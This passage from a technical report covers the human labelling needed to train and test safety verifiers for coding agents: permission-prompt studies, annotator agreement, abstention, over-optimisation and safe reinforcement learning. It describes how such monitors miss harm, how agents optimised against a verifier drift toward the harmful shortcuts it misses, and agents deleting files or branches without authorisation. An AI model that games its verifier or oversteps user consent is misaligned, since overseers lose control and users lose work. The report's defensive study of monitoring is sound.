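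Random mistakes in the labels can't be the whole explanation. Selection helped three of Zhou and Biyik's methods even though some of the simulated labels were wrong, and Asghari and colleagues' simulator drew every choice at random. Systematic disagreement between people could matter more, but Zhao and Jun beat random selection on labels that also came from many different people.

The crowd-label experiment may have failed simply because the reward models had learned too little to guide which judgments to collect next. None of the five methods, with or without selection, predicted the crowd workers' choices well. The experiment also had only five runs per task, compared with 12 for the simulated labels, so it could have missed a small benefit from selection.

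Simulated raters don't guarantee a saving either, because Oh and colleagues used models as judges and found no saving. Simulated raters can also make a saving look larger than it would be with people, since a simulator applies one fixed set of preferences and never misreads a question. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the simulator also graded the final result, so any quirk the tuned model learned from it counted as success. Only two of the comparisons in the table used choices by real people, and their results were opposite.

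Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that modern language models have learned so much in pretraining that almost any sample of comparisons is enough to steer them. This fits the image experiments of Werner and colleagues, in which pretraining mattered far more than selection. But the Asghari and Melikidze teams started from pretrained models with eight or nine billion parameters, larger than any Oh and colleagues tested, and still found large savings in tuning. Pretraining may reduce the benefit of selection, but it doesn't always remove it.

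Weak baselines also explain some of the reported savings. Oh and colleagues' random baseline, which proved hard to beat, used online learning, while Asghari and colleagues' standard method did not. Part of the tenfold saving therefore comes from online learning, which the random baseline already had. Similarly, Zhou and Biyik's method of tracking uncertainty learned so well from random questions that selecting questions brought no significant improvement. Selection helped the ensemble most, but the ensemble with selected questions still did worse on average than their method with random ones. A builder may gain more from a better way of learning from labels than from a better way of choosing them.

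The selection rule also matters. In Melikidze and colleagues' comparison, three established rules led to worse-tuned models than random choice did, while their two new rules did much better. When Zhou and Biyik requested judgments where the models disagreed most, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, neither of their two best methods beat random choice. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so another might still reduce the number of judgments needed.

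The variety of the answers probably matters too, though none of these studies tested it separately. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among answers from 30 models, some very good and some very bad. Oh and colleagues could choose only among answers that one model wrote to the same prompt, which tend to be alike. When all the candidates are about equally informative, no selection rule can do much better than picking at random. The actions in a coding agent's log vary enormously in how informative they are, with thousands of file listings for every ambiguous deletion.

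These results support a modest estimate of how much work selection saves when the collection already contains plenty of harmful actions. If random choice needs 10,000 judgments, or 83 hours, reducing that by a factor of 1.5 saves 28 hours. In a raw log where harm is rare, selection could save much more, or it could miss whole kinds of harm, as the experiments with uncertainty sampling showed. Comparisons between answers can't show which would happen.

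### Labels on single steps

Some reward models learn from judgments much more like those people make about an agent's actions. A process reward model checks a solution to a math problem step by step to find the first mistake. People label each step as right or wrong given the earlier steps, without comparing it with another solution. They usually stop at the first error, because it is hard to say what would count as correct after that. Someone reviewing a coding agent's session has the same difficulty once the agent has deleted the wrong branch.

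The best-known collection is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. At 30 seconds per label, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to produce them.

To make good use of that time, they mostly showed people convincing wrong answers, meaning solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final result was wrong. A computer can check the final result without using human time. A solution that fails this check must contain a mistake, and a high rating means the reward model probably overlooked it. The method therefore targets confident errors, which uncertainty sampling tends to miss.

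The builder of a coding agent can do something similar with sessions that ended badly even though the verifier allowed every action. Signs of a bad ending include a user restoring a deleted file from a backup, reversing a change or reporting an incident. Someone then reads the session to find the action that caused the damage. But harm, unlike a wrong number at the end of a calculation, may go unnoticed for months, so a session without complaints isn't necessarily safe.

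Lightman and colleagues estimated that labels are 2.6 times as effective when the solutions are mostly convincing wrong answers instead of a random sample. The estimate came from a smaller experiment in which a large reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained a small model on one solution per problem and used it to rate 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions they selected for labelling, 80% were the wrong answers rated most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. They then trained new models on different numbers of selected and random solutions, and compared the slopes of the two trend lines. The result for the largest selected set fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because that set used a fifth of the available solutions, so they couldn't be as selective.

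Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, roughly halved the number of labels needed with a method closer to uncertainty sampling. Their model, ActPRM, has many small output layers that each estimate whether a step is correct. The method selects a solution for labeling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average estimate has less than 95% confidence or the estimates vary by more than a small threshold. Using both tests worked better than using either alone. Another language model, QwQ-32B, supplied the labels.

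ActPRM needed labels for half of a pool of 100,000 solutions to match a model trained on the whole labeled pool. Both scored 0.673 out of 1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. With the same number of labels, a model trained on randomly chosen solutions scored 3.3 percentage points lower. With labels for 62.5% of the pool, ActPRM scored 0.680, slightly higher than the model trained on all of it.

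The comparison with random choice has two weaknesses. Duan and colleagues used intermediate results from the run on all the data, which was in random order, rather than training separate models on random halves of the pool. A model trained to completion on 50,000 random solutions might have done somewhat better. They also picked the two thresholds after trying 12 combinations on the same benchmark. Most of the other combinations beat random choice too, so the advantage is probably real but may be slightly overstated.

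The researchers then applied ActPRM to more than a million new solutions, had a model label the 60% on which ActPRM was uncertain, and trained on those. The resulting model beat two leading models of the same size, using an estimated 20% and 6% as much computing for labelling as they did. Selection explains only a small part of that difference, since skipping 40% of the solutions reduces the computing by a factor of just 1.7. The rest comes from how much computing each project used to label a solution and how many solutions it labelled.

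ActPRM selects whole solutions for labeling, which would work badly for long agent sessions. If each step independently has a 5% chance of looking uncertain, a ten-step solution has a 40% chance of needing labels and a 100-action session has a 99% chance, so people would have to read nearly every session. A builder would do better to select single actions and show people only as much of the earlier conversation as they need to judge them.

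## Judgments from people and judgments from models

Choosing the right actions to ask about helps only if the answers are reliable. A builder can collect answers from users who approve or refuse commands as they work, from trained reviewers with time to read the conversation, or from another language model. Users' approvals and refusals take almost no effort to collect, but they make poor labels.

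### How often people stop a dangerous command

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

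Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Of 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode and the testers both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. Auto mode blocked another 800 that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. Also blocking every command that testers blocked would have raised auto mode's catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

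The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. The researchers decided what counted as dangerous and chose clear cases, so the result is weak evidence about vague requests like the one to clean up old branches. Anthropic also makes the classifier, and it gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this study. Most importantly, the study measured quick clicking rather than careful review. Anthropic itself calls a switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

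People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in this group approved 46% of the seven.

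These people had only 18 prompts to read, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. People would be less alert if 999 actions in 1,000 were harmless. Some of the approvals in the study were also probably not mistakes. Of those who judged every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't asked for, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Many may have wanted the call. A user who approves an action also authorises it, so the approval doesn't show whether a verifier should have let the action run without asking.

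### Approval clicks as training labels

Suppose a builder treats every refused action as harmful and every approved one as harmless. The share of refused actions that really are harmful is

b · c / (b · c + (1 − b) · f),

where b is the base rate, c is the share of harmful actions that people refuse and f is the share of harmless actions that they refuse. Users of Claude Code refuse 3% of real permission prompts, and nearly all of those are probably harmless, so 3% serves here as an illustrative value for f. The table applies the formula to 100,000 actions at the assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000. The careful reviewer in the last row is invented.

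| Who judges | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Share of refused actions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 14 of 100 | 2,997 | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5 of 100 | 2,997 | 0.2% |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 60 of 100 | 5,894 | 1.0% |
| Careful reviewer who catches 95% and wrongly refuses 1% | 95 of 100 | 999 | 9% |

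If people click the way Anthropic's testers did, more than 99% of the "harmful" labels are wrong, and 86 of the 100 harmful actions are labeled "harmless". A verifier trained to predict these clicks would mostly learn which harmless commands people reject.

Collecting more approvals doesn't remove the errors in them, because those errors are not random. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. Approval prompts can also omit information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

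Refusals are still useful for deciding what to review. In the first row of the table, harm is about 4.5 times as common among refused actions as in the whole log. Reviewing all 3,011 refused actions would take 25 hours and turn up about 14 harmful ones, while finding 14 in a random sample would take over 110 hours. But reviewing refusals would turn up only the kinds of harm that users already notice.

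### How far trained reviewers agree

People who judge actions slowly, with written guidelines, usually reach the same verdict. For *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) collected 2,264 actions by agents operating a computer. Three annotators independently decided whether each action served the user's request and, if not, what was wrong with it. Their agreement was 0.84 on a version of kappa for more than two people. The annotation took 6,792 judgments, or about 57 hours at 30 seconds each.

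Other studies of agents report similar figures. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 complete runs. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts agreed on 85% of 40 borderline outputs from phone agents. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.78 for safety verdicts on phone agents' runs.

How often annotators agree depends heavily on the question. Annotators for *AgentBoundary* (2026) gave identical scores 91.5% of the time when rating the risk of an agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time when rating its helpfulness. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe runs. Their labels matched the final ones 80% to 88% of the time for the type of harm, and 60% to 72% of the time for how the agent had failed. A builder who needs only a verdict should therefore not ask annotators for more detail.

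Finer verdicts can also take many hours to collect on a large scale. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests and answers with images instead of agent actions, two people chose between allowing, warning, reviewing and refusing in each of 27,819 cases. They agreed on 85.5% of the cases. At 30 seconds per judgment, their combined work would have taken 464 hours.

High agreement on a benchmark doesn't guarantee reliable labels on a raw log, where harm is much rarer. Two reviewers like the careful one in the table, who make their mistakes independently, agree 94% of the time on a collection that is half harmful, with a kappa of 0.88. On the coding agent's log, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is only 0.08 because they would agree almost as often by chance. Most of the actions either reviewer flags in that log are harmless.

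### One judgment on many actions, or several on a few

Labelling platforms usually take a majority vote among several workers, as *Minority Reports* (2025) describes. If each person errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%,

and a majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. But three votes on each of 1,000 actions take as much work as one vote on each of 3,000.

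For training, single votes are often better, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. The earlier comparison with a biased coin gives a rough estimate, in which a label's value grows with the square of the gap between its chances of being right and wrong. A single vote has a gap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it is worth 0.64 of a perfect label, while a majority of three is worth 0.89. This makes 3,000 judgments worth about 1,900 perfect labels if each goes to a new action, and about 900 if people judge 1,000 actions three times each. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for cases where examples are cheap, judgments are expensive and the workers are good enough.

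Finding a harmful action at random, however, takes about 1,000 judgments, so it makes sense to check each one again. Suppose one careful reviewer judges all 100,000 actions and flags 1,094 of them, 95 of which are harmful. Two more people then judge only the flagged actions, and they keep the label if at least one of them agrees with it. This adds 18 hours to the original 833 and removes all but about 20 of the 999 false flags, so the share of flagged actions that are harmful rises from 9% to 83%. Having three people judge every action would take 2,500 hours and find only four or five more harmful actions.

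*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) automates the choice between collecting another judgment on an already labeled example and a first judgment on a new one, by estimating which would improve the classifier more. On image and tabular data, it produced more accurate classifiers with far fewer judgments than many common methods for choosing examples.

Test labels need repeated checks more than training labels do, because mistakes in them directly distort the measured error rate. Suppose a verifier misses 2% of harmful actions, but 5% of the test examples labeled "harmful" are really harmless. If the verifier correctly allows those, its measured miss rate is about 7%, so it appears to miss a 5% target even though its true rate is within it.

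Majority voting makes judgments worse when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands 13.6% of the time. If three people judged a dangerous command independently at that rate, a majority would refuse it only 5% of the time.

Shared blind spots also limit what voting can do. If nobody recognises 10% of harmful actions and each person independently misses 5% of the rest, one person misses 14.5% of all harmful actions and a majority vote of three people misses 10.7%. Adding more voters cannot bring the rate below 10%.

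Such blind spots arise whenever the judges all lack the same information. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs dangerous tasks with safe counterparts. In one pair, the user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the same command in two projects. The command is harmless in one but runs a damaging tool in the other. Language models that judged only the text blocked dangerous commands and their safe counterparts alike, and a panel of people reading the same text would have no better way to tell them apart. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing the actual effects reduced both. Anthropic has made a similar change to auto mode, which now receives the state of the Git repository before it judges a command that could discard unsaved work.

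### Asking which of two actions is riskier

People can also compare two actions instead of judging one. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, show how much this can save when the answers are always right. In their simplest case, each action has two features and a straight line separates the harmful actions from the harmless ones. The algorithm works in rounds:

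1. Draw 30 unlabelled actions at random and ask for a verdict on each.
2. Within each verdict, ask which of two actions is closer to the line, and repeat until the closest one is clear.
3. From that action and its neighbours on the edge of the group, work out a wedge in which every action must have the same verdict.
4. Label everything in the two wedges without asking, and start again with the remaining actions.

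A round takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of settling half the remaining actions. For 100,000 actions, that comes to about 34 rounds and 2,000 questions. If a comparison takes a minute, because a person has to read two actions, the work takes about 25 hours. With verdicts alone, the learner may have to ask about every action, which would take 833 hours.

The method works even if none of the 30 actions is harmful, which is an advantage when harm is rare. Comparisons still show which of the 30 comes closest to being harmful, whereas 30 "harmless" verdicts would not show where harm begins.

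With three or more features, comparisons no longer reduce the number of questions in the worst case. Kane and colleagues show that they still do if no action lies very close to the boundary, or if each feature has few possible values. The second condition fits a coding agent fairly well, since many of its features are yes-or-no questions. Twenty such features allow about a million combinations, and a learner that can ask only for verdicts may need one for every combination. With comparisons, the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of features, which is 400 here before constants and logarithms.

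They explain these results with a counterpart to the star number, called the inference dimension. It is the smallest k such that, in any set of k actions, the verdict on at least one follows from the answers about the others. The number of questions needed grows with log(1/ε) if the inference dimension is finite and with 1/ε if it is infinite.

The wording of the question matters because "riskier" can mean more damaging or more important to block. Wiping a test database at the user's request does more damage than deleting one shared branch without permission, but a verifier should block only the branch deletion. The proofs also assume that people rank actions by the same score that separates harmful actions from harmless ones.

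### Four verifiers that need few human labels

Recent verifiers either get most of their training labels from models or fixed rules, or use none. Auto mode is a language model with written instructions. It doesn't judge actions that only read or search, or edits inside the project folder, but it judges most other actions. A fixed part of the instructions explains how to work out what an action really does and what the user has authorised. Users can edit three other parts: the systems to trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. The model checks the blocking rules first, then the exceptions, then the user's intent.

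The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the output because it may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. But without them, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. The system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

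Anthropic compared versions of this design on its small set of real overeager actions. Restoring the explanations and tool output made the results worse. A version given only commands missed the fewest harmful actions, but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Every comparison used the same human labels, so testing another version required no new judgments.

*AgentDoG* describes training on more than 100,000 generated runs, each labeled before it was written. A planning model sets whether the agent will handle a risk safely or fail, and other models write the run to match. Programs and a language model then check that the run fits its label, and about 52% of runs pass.

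For the 500 test runs, four models from different companies voted on each verdict. They were unanimous on 273 runs. Two experts independently reviewed each of the other 227, and a third settled their disagreements. People also checked a random fifth of the unanimous runs (about 55) and confirmed every label, bringing the total to at least 509 human judgments. With a sample that small, up to about 5% of the unanimous labels could still be wrong.

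In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate how risk builds up over a run, using an existing collection with a label for each step. The network takes about 25 milliseconds per check. For three other collections, GPT-5.1 proposed step labels, two people reviewed them independently, and the team settled any disagreements. The reviewers chose exactly the same first dangerous step in 80% to 88% of runs. If they could see GPT-5.1's suggestions, this may overstate how often they would have agreed without them.

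DreamGuard missed 4% of unsafe runs in the test part of the collection it was trained on, and wrongly flagged 4% of safe runs there. In the other three collections, it missed 23% to 26% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 10% to 29% of safe ones. A builder therefore needs labeled test runs from the agent that the verifier will check, even if the training labels came free from elsewhere.

Tri-Guard can let a plan proceed, refuse it or tell the agent to revise it. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 5,288 runs and labelled them by a fixed rule based on the type of task and the tools the agent called. A larger model, GPT-5.4, then wrote a safety analysis and a decision for each run, and Tri-Guard learned to imitate both.

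| Verifier | Source of training labels | Human judgments reported |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | None, written rules instead | 52 harmful actions from refusals and later reports |
| AgentDoG | The plan behind each generated run | At least 509, all on test runs |
| DreamGuard | An existing collection | Two reviewers for three test collections, no total given |
| Tri-Guard | A fixed rule, with explanations from GPT-5.4 | None |

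Labelling AgentDoG's training runs by hand would have taken over 800 hours even at 30 seconds each, and reading a whole run takes longer than that. Having a model label them removes nearly all of this work, but people still have to write the rules, settle disputed cases and judge the test examples. A bad rule does more damage than a bad label. If a rule treats "clean up" as permission for batch deletions, every run of that kind gets the wrong label.

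### How errors pass from one model to another

A verifier trained on another model's labels learns to repeat that model's mistakes. Suppose the labelling model accepts vague approvals too easily and so labels 17% of harmful actions harmless. A verifier that imitates it perfectly will also miss 17% of harmful actions, but its measured miss rate will be zero if the same model labels the test set.

Discarding doubtful labels can make this worse. Sun and colleagues dropped every example on which GPT-5.4 disagreed with their rule, and gave more weight to its confident answers. This removes some wrong labels but also the cases that GPT-5.4 gets wrong, so Tri-Guard never learns from them. Training also changed the balance between Tri-Guard's two kinds of error. The success rate of attacks that placed malicious instructions in the user's request rose from 6% before training to 13% after, while the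 share of original tasks that agents completed rose from 26% to 65%.

Shared errors can also affect comparisons between verifiers. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. If the grading model interprets consent the way auto mode does, it will overlook some of the harmful actions that auto mode allowed, which would make auto mode look better than it is. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain part of the difference.

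Language models match people on clear cases. In *LPS-Bench*, a model gave the same verdict as two annotators on 202 of 210 runs, but this leaves out the six runs on which the annotators disagreed. Sending a model's uncertain cases to people catches only some of its errors. Yan tested a language model that sorted an agent's tools by what they can do, so that a user could forbid a whole category. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. Referring its low-confidence answers to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

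Asking the model the same question several times can reveal some of the remaining doubt. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, it changed its answer about what the tool does for five of them, but for none of ten clear ones. Repetition can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

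A builder should therefore have people check some labels on which the models agree. People can judge 299 randomly chosen examples of those labeled "harmful" in about two and a half hours, and if they find no mistakes, the error rate for those labels is below 1% by the zero-miss rule. Ruling out rare mistakes among the "harmless" labels still takes tens of thousands of judgments, whether a person or a model supplied the original labels.

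## Judgments needed after the verifier is in use

A verifier still needs human judgments after release. It refers doubtful actions to people every day, and its old test results gradually stop applying as the agent it checks changes. But allowing it to refer the closest calls to people can greatly reduce the number of training judgments it needs.

### What a referral saves in training

Learning theorists price referrals with Chow's error, from a 1970 paper by Chow. A wrong verdict counts as one error and a referral as slightly less than half of one:

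Chow's error = share of actions with a wrong verdict + (1/2 − γ) × share of actions referred.

With γ = 0.01, the penalty for a referral is 0.49, while the average penalty for a coin flip is 0.5. The referral penalty is deliberately high so that the verifier gains by referring an action only if its own verdict would be little better than a guess.

In the earlier example, vague clean-up requests make up a tenth of all actions, and people split 55 to 45 on them. Giving the majority's verdict on these requests adds 4.5 percentage points to the error, giving the opposite verdict adds 5.5, and referring them all adds 4.9. A verifier that refers them is therefore within 0.4 points of the best classifier, whichever way the majority leans. If the target for the excess error is 0.5 points, the builder can stop asking for judgments once it is clear that people are closely split, instead of collecting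 about 270 to find out which way the majority leans.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove a general version in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*. Apart from smaller factors, their learner needs about

(d · θ / γ²) · log²(1/ε)

labels, however people's mistakes are distributed and even if no classifier in the set is right about everything. Tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the last factor by 4. Without abstention, the number of labels can grow with 1/ε², which rises by a factor of 10,000. The condition is that the disagreement coefficient θ stays bounded as ε shrinks, as it does for cut-offs on a risk score.

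The factor 1/γ² is 10,000 when the penalty for a referral is 0.49. That is as large as 1/ε² for ε = 0.01, so the guarantee shows no saving in training judgments unless ε is much smaller than 0.01. At a penalty of 0.25, the factor is only 16. A lower penalty reduces the number of training judgments, but the verifier then refers more actions every day.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm is too slow to run in general. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, give a practical one, which uses models that estimate the probability that an action is harmful:

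1. Keep every model that fits the labels so far about as well as the best one.
2. For each new action, find the lowest and highest probability that any of these models gives.
3. If both are within γ of 50%, mark the action for referral and don't ask for a label.
4. Otherwise, if both are on the same side of 50%, give that verdict and don't ask.
5. In all other cases, ask a person.

With γ = 0.01, a range of 49.5% to 50.5% leads to a referral, one of 60% to 90% leads to a block, and one of 30% to 80% leads to a question. The number of labels again grows only with a power of log(1/ε). For linear models this holds however the data are distributed, because Zhu and Nowak's version of the disagreement coefficient never exceeds the number of features. This bound on labels requires one of the models to give nearly the true probability for every action.

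Step 3 also prevents a common waste of labels in uncertainty sampling. If people are evenly split on an action, the model's prediction stays uncertain however many labels it gets, so a learner that always queries uncertain actions can use up its labels there. Zhu and Nowak construct problems on which any such learner does badly and theirs does not. Their verifier also refers an action to people only if it really is a close call, so people don't have to judge obvious cases.

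Part of the saving comes from comparing a verifier that can abstain with the best classifier that can't, as the theorems do. Zhu and Nowak point out that the saving disappears when the comparison is with the best verifier that can also abstain, because the learner then has to determine whether an action falls just inside or just outside the band around 50%, which can again take about 1/ε² labels.

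Chow's error also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is wrong for most action verifiers. If a referral counts as 0.49 of an error, the verifier should allow an action with a 30% chance of being harmful, since allowing it adds only 0.3 errors on average. A builder who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 referrals should have the verifier ask a person before allowing any action with more than a 0.1% chance of harm, which is the average risk at the assumed base rate.

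### What referrals cost every day

Suppose the coding agents at a large company propose 100,000 actions a day. Referring 1% of them to people would require 1,000 judgments and more than eight hours of work a day, or about 250 hours in a 30-day month. Referring 0.1% would require 100 judgments and 50 minutes a day, or 25 hours a month. At the higher rate, people would make 59,000 judgments in about two months, as many as the simplest random test of a 5% miss rate requires.

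People may also give better answers when they are asked less often. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because plans give people more to object to. Still, they fit the finding that testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen. With a hundred referrals spread over many users, each person would probably see few enough to read them.

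Referrals also provide labels, and a verifier in use gets few others, because people don't normally report whether an action it allowed was harmful. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation. For each item, the system either calls an expert, who gives the right answer for a fee, or guesses and gets no feedback. The aim is to keep the total cost of calls and wrong guesses low.

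The cautious algorithm remembers the items the expert has labelled and draws the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) around those with the same label. It guesses a new item's label only if the item falls inside one of these regions, and otherwise calls the expert. If the true regions are also convex, it never guesses wrong. When each action has a single risk score and there are two possible verdicts, the expected number of calls over T actions is at most 4 · ln(T + 1), which is about 46 for 100,000 actions and 55 for a million.

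The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added, because the regions cover little of the space until the number of items is exponential in the number of features. For 20 features, e^20 is about 485 million. Harmful actions of unrelated kinds also wouldn't form one convex region. Réveillard and colleagues therefore also tried a version that guesses if an item is much closer to one region than to any other. On groups of similar Quora questions, it had the lowest total penalty of the four methods they compared. The penalty for a wrong guess was ten times that for a call, which is small compared with the harm of deleting a database.

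All of this assumes that items keep coming independently from the same source. Réveillard and colleagues show that every algorithm does badly if an adversary chooses the items. The adversary can keep picking items close to the boundary between two labels, so the system either asks for a human judgment nearly every time or keeps making mistakes.

### When the agent changes

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, can happen without anyone being hostile. A coding agent's actions shift when the company installs a new language model, connects new tools or gives the agent longer tasks. The new mix of harmful actions can raise the miss rate even if the verifier stays the same. In the Atari experiments, the Road Runner agent played for 16 million frames before it found an unfamiliar position where the Blocker failed.

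The shift is worse if training rewards the agent for getting past the verifier, because training then favours whatever the verifier allows, including the harmful actions it misses. Suppose an agent drafts several actions and takes the allowed one that most advances its task. One draft in ten is a harmful shortcut that advances the task more than any harmless draft, and the verifier misses 5% of these shortcuts, so 0.5% of drafts are both harmful and allowed. With one draft, the agent takes a harmful action 0.5% of the time. This rises to 5% with ten drafts and 39% with 100, although the verifier still blocks 95% of the harmful drafts.

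Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. This is over-optimisation, a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

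One way to optimise is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed

gain = D · (α − β · D),

where D is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at D = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance.

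Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. More labels helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the results, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

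Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that tune a language model directly on comparisons, with a curve of the same form as the one Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

The 2022 experiments left open how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer and test it. The best achievable gain grows roughly with

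√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks making things worse. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of answers that one can safely choose among grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

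The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely for reward models of three sizes, and somewhat less closely when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers again used a model in place of human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model. They measured average quality, which could hide rare harm.

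If the same holds for verifiers, a builder can't make up for heavy optimisation by collecting more labels of the old kind, and would do better to collect fresh labels on what the agent now does. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels in each, adds β · D · log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, up to some limit. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they didn't test. A prudent builder would also keep the verifier that guards the finished agent out of the agent's training.

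### Asking about safety while the agent learns

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022), Bennett, Misra and Kallus have the agent itself look for the situations that people need to judge. Their algorithm, SABRE, is for an agent that learns by trial and error but must never take an unsafe action, such as a cleaning robot that mustn't roll down the stairs. People give verdicts only between episodes (complete attempts at the task), on situations the agent has already been in, whereas Saunders and colleagues needed a person to watch every move as it happened.

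The algorithm applies CAL's rule of asking only where classifiers disagree:

1. Keep every safety classifier that fits all the labels so far, and treat an action as safe only if all of them allow it.
2. Using only actions known to be safe, train the agent to reach situations where the classifiers disagree about some possible action.
3. Let it run for a number of episodes, then ask people about every disputed action in the situations it reached.
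4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then add the actions that have turned out to be safe to those the agent may use, and start again.
5. At the end, train the agent on its real task, still using only actions known to be safe.

Under the theory's assumptions, the agent never takes an unsafe action, not even with a small probability. With high probability, it also ends up nearly as good at its task as the best safe agent. The number of labels is at most about

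A · H² · D · θ² · d · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ),

apart from smaller factors. Here A is the number of possible actions at each step, H is the number of steps in an episode, D measures how varied the situations are that safe behaviour can lead to, ε is the acceptable shortfall in performance and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The number of episodes grows at least with H⁴/ε, so people judge a shrinking share of what the agent encounters. In a small simulated test with five-step episodes, SABRE needed labels for about 0.2% of the situation–action pairs and took no unsafe actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning took many.

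The bound is less encouraging for long tasks because of the factor H²: sessions of 100 steps need 400 times as many labels as sessions of five. SABRE also needs a course of action known to be safe from the start. A robot can stand still, for example, and a coding agent can stop and ask.

The most important assumption is that people never make mistakes. A single wrong "safe" label eliminates the true safety rule, after which the remaining classifiers may all allow a harmful action. If people mislabel 1% of actions, the chance of at least one mistake in 300 labels is 95%. The true rule must also be among the classifiers at the start. With a large neural network, SABRE has the same problem as CAL, because the classifiers would still give conflicting answers on nearly every action and the agent could hardly act. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on a correct set of classifiers a major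 limitation.

### Find, fix and retest

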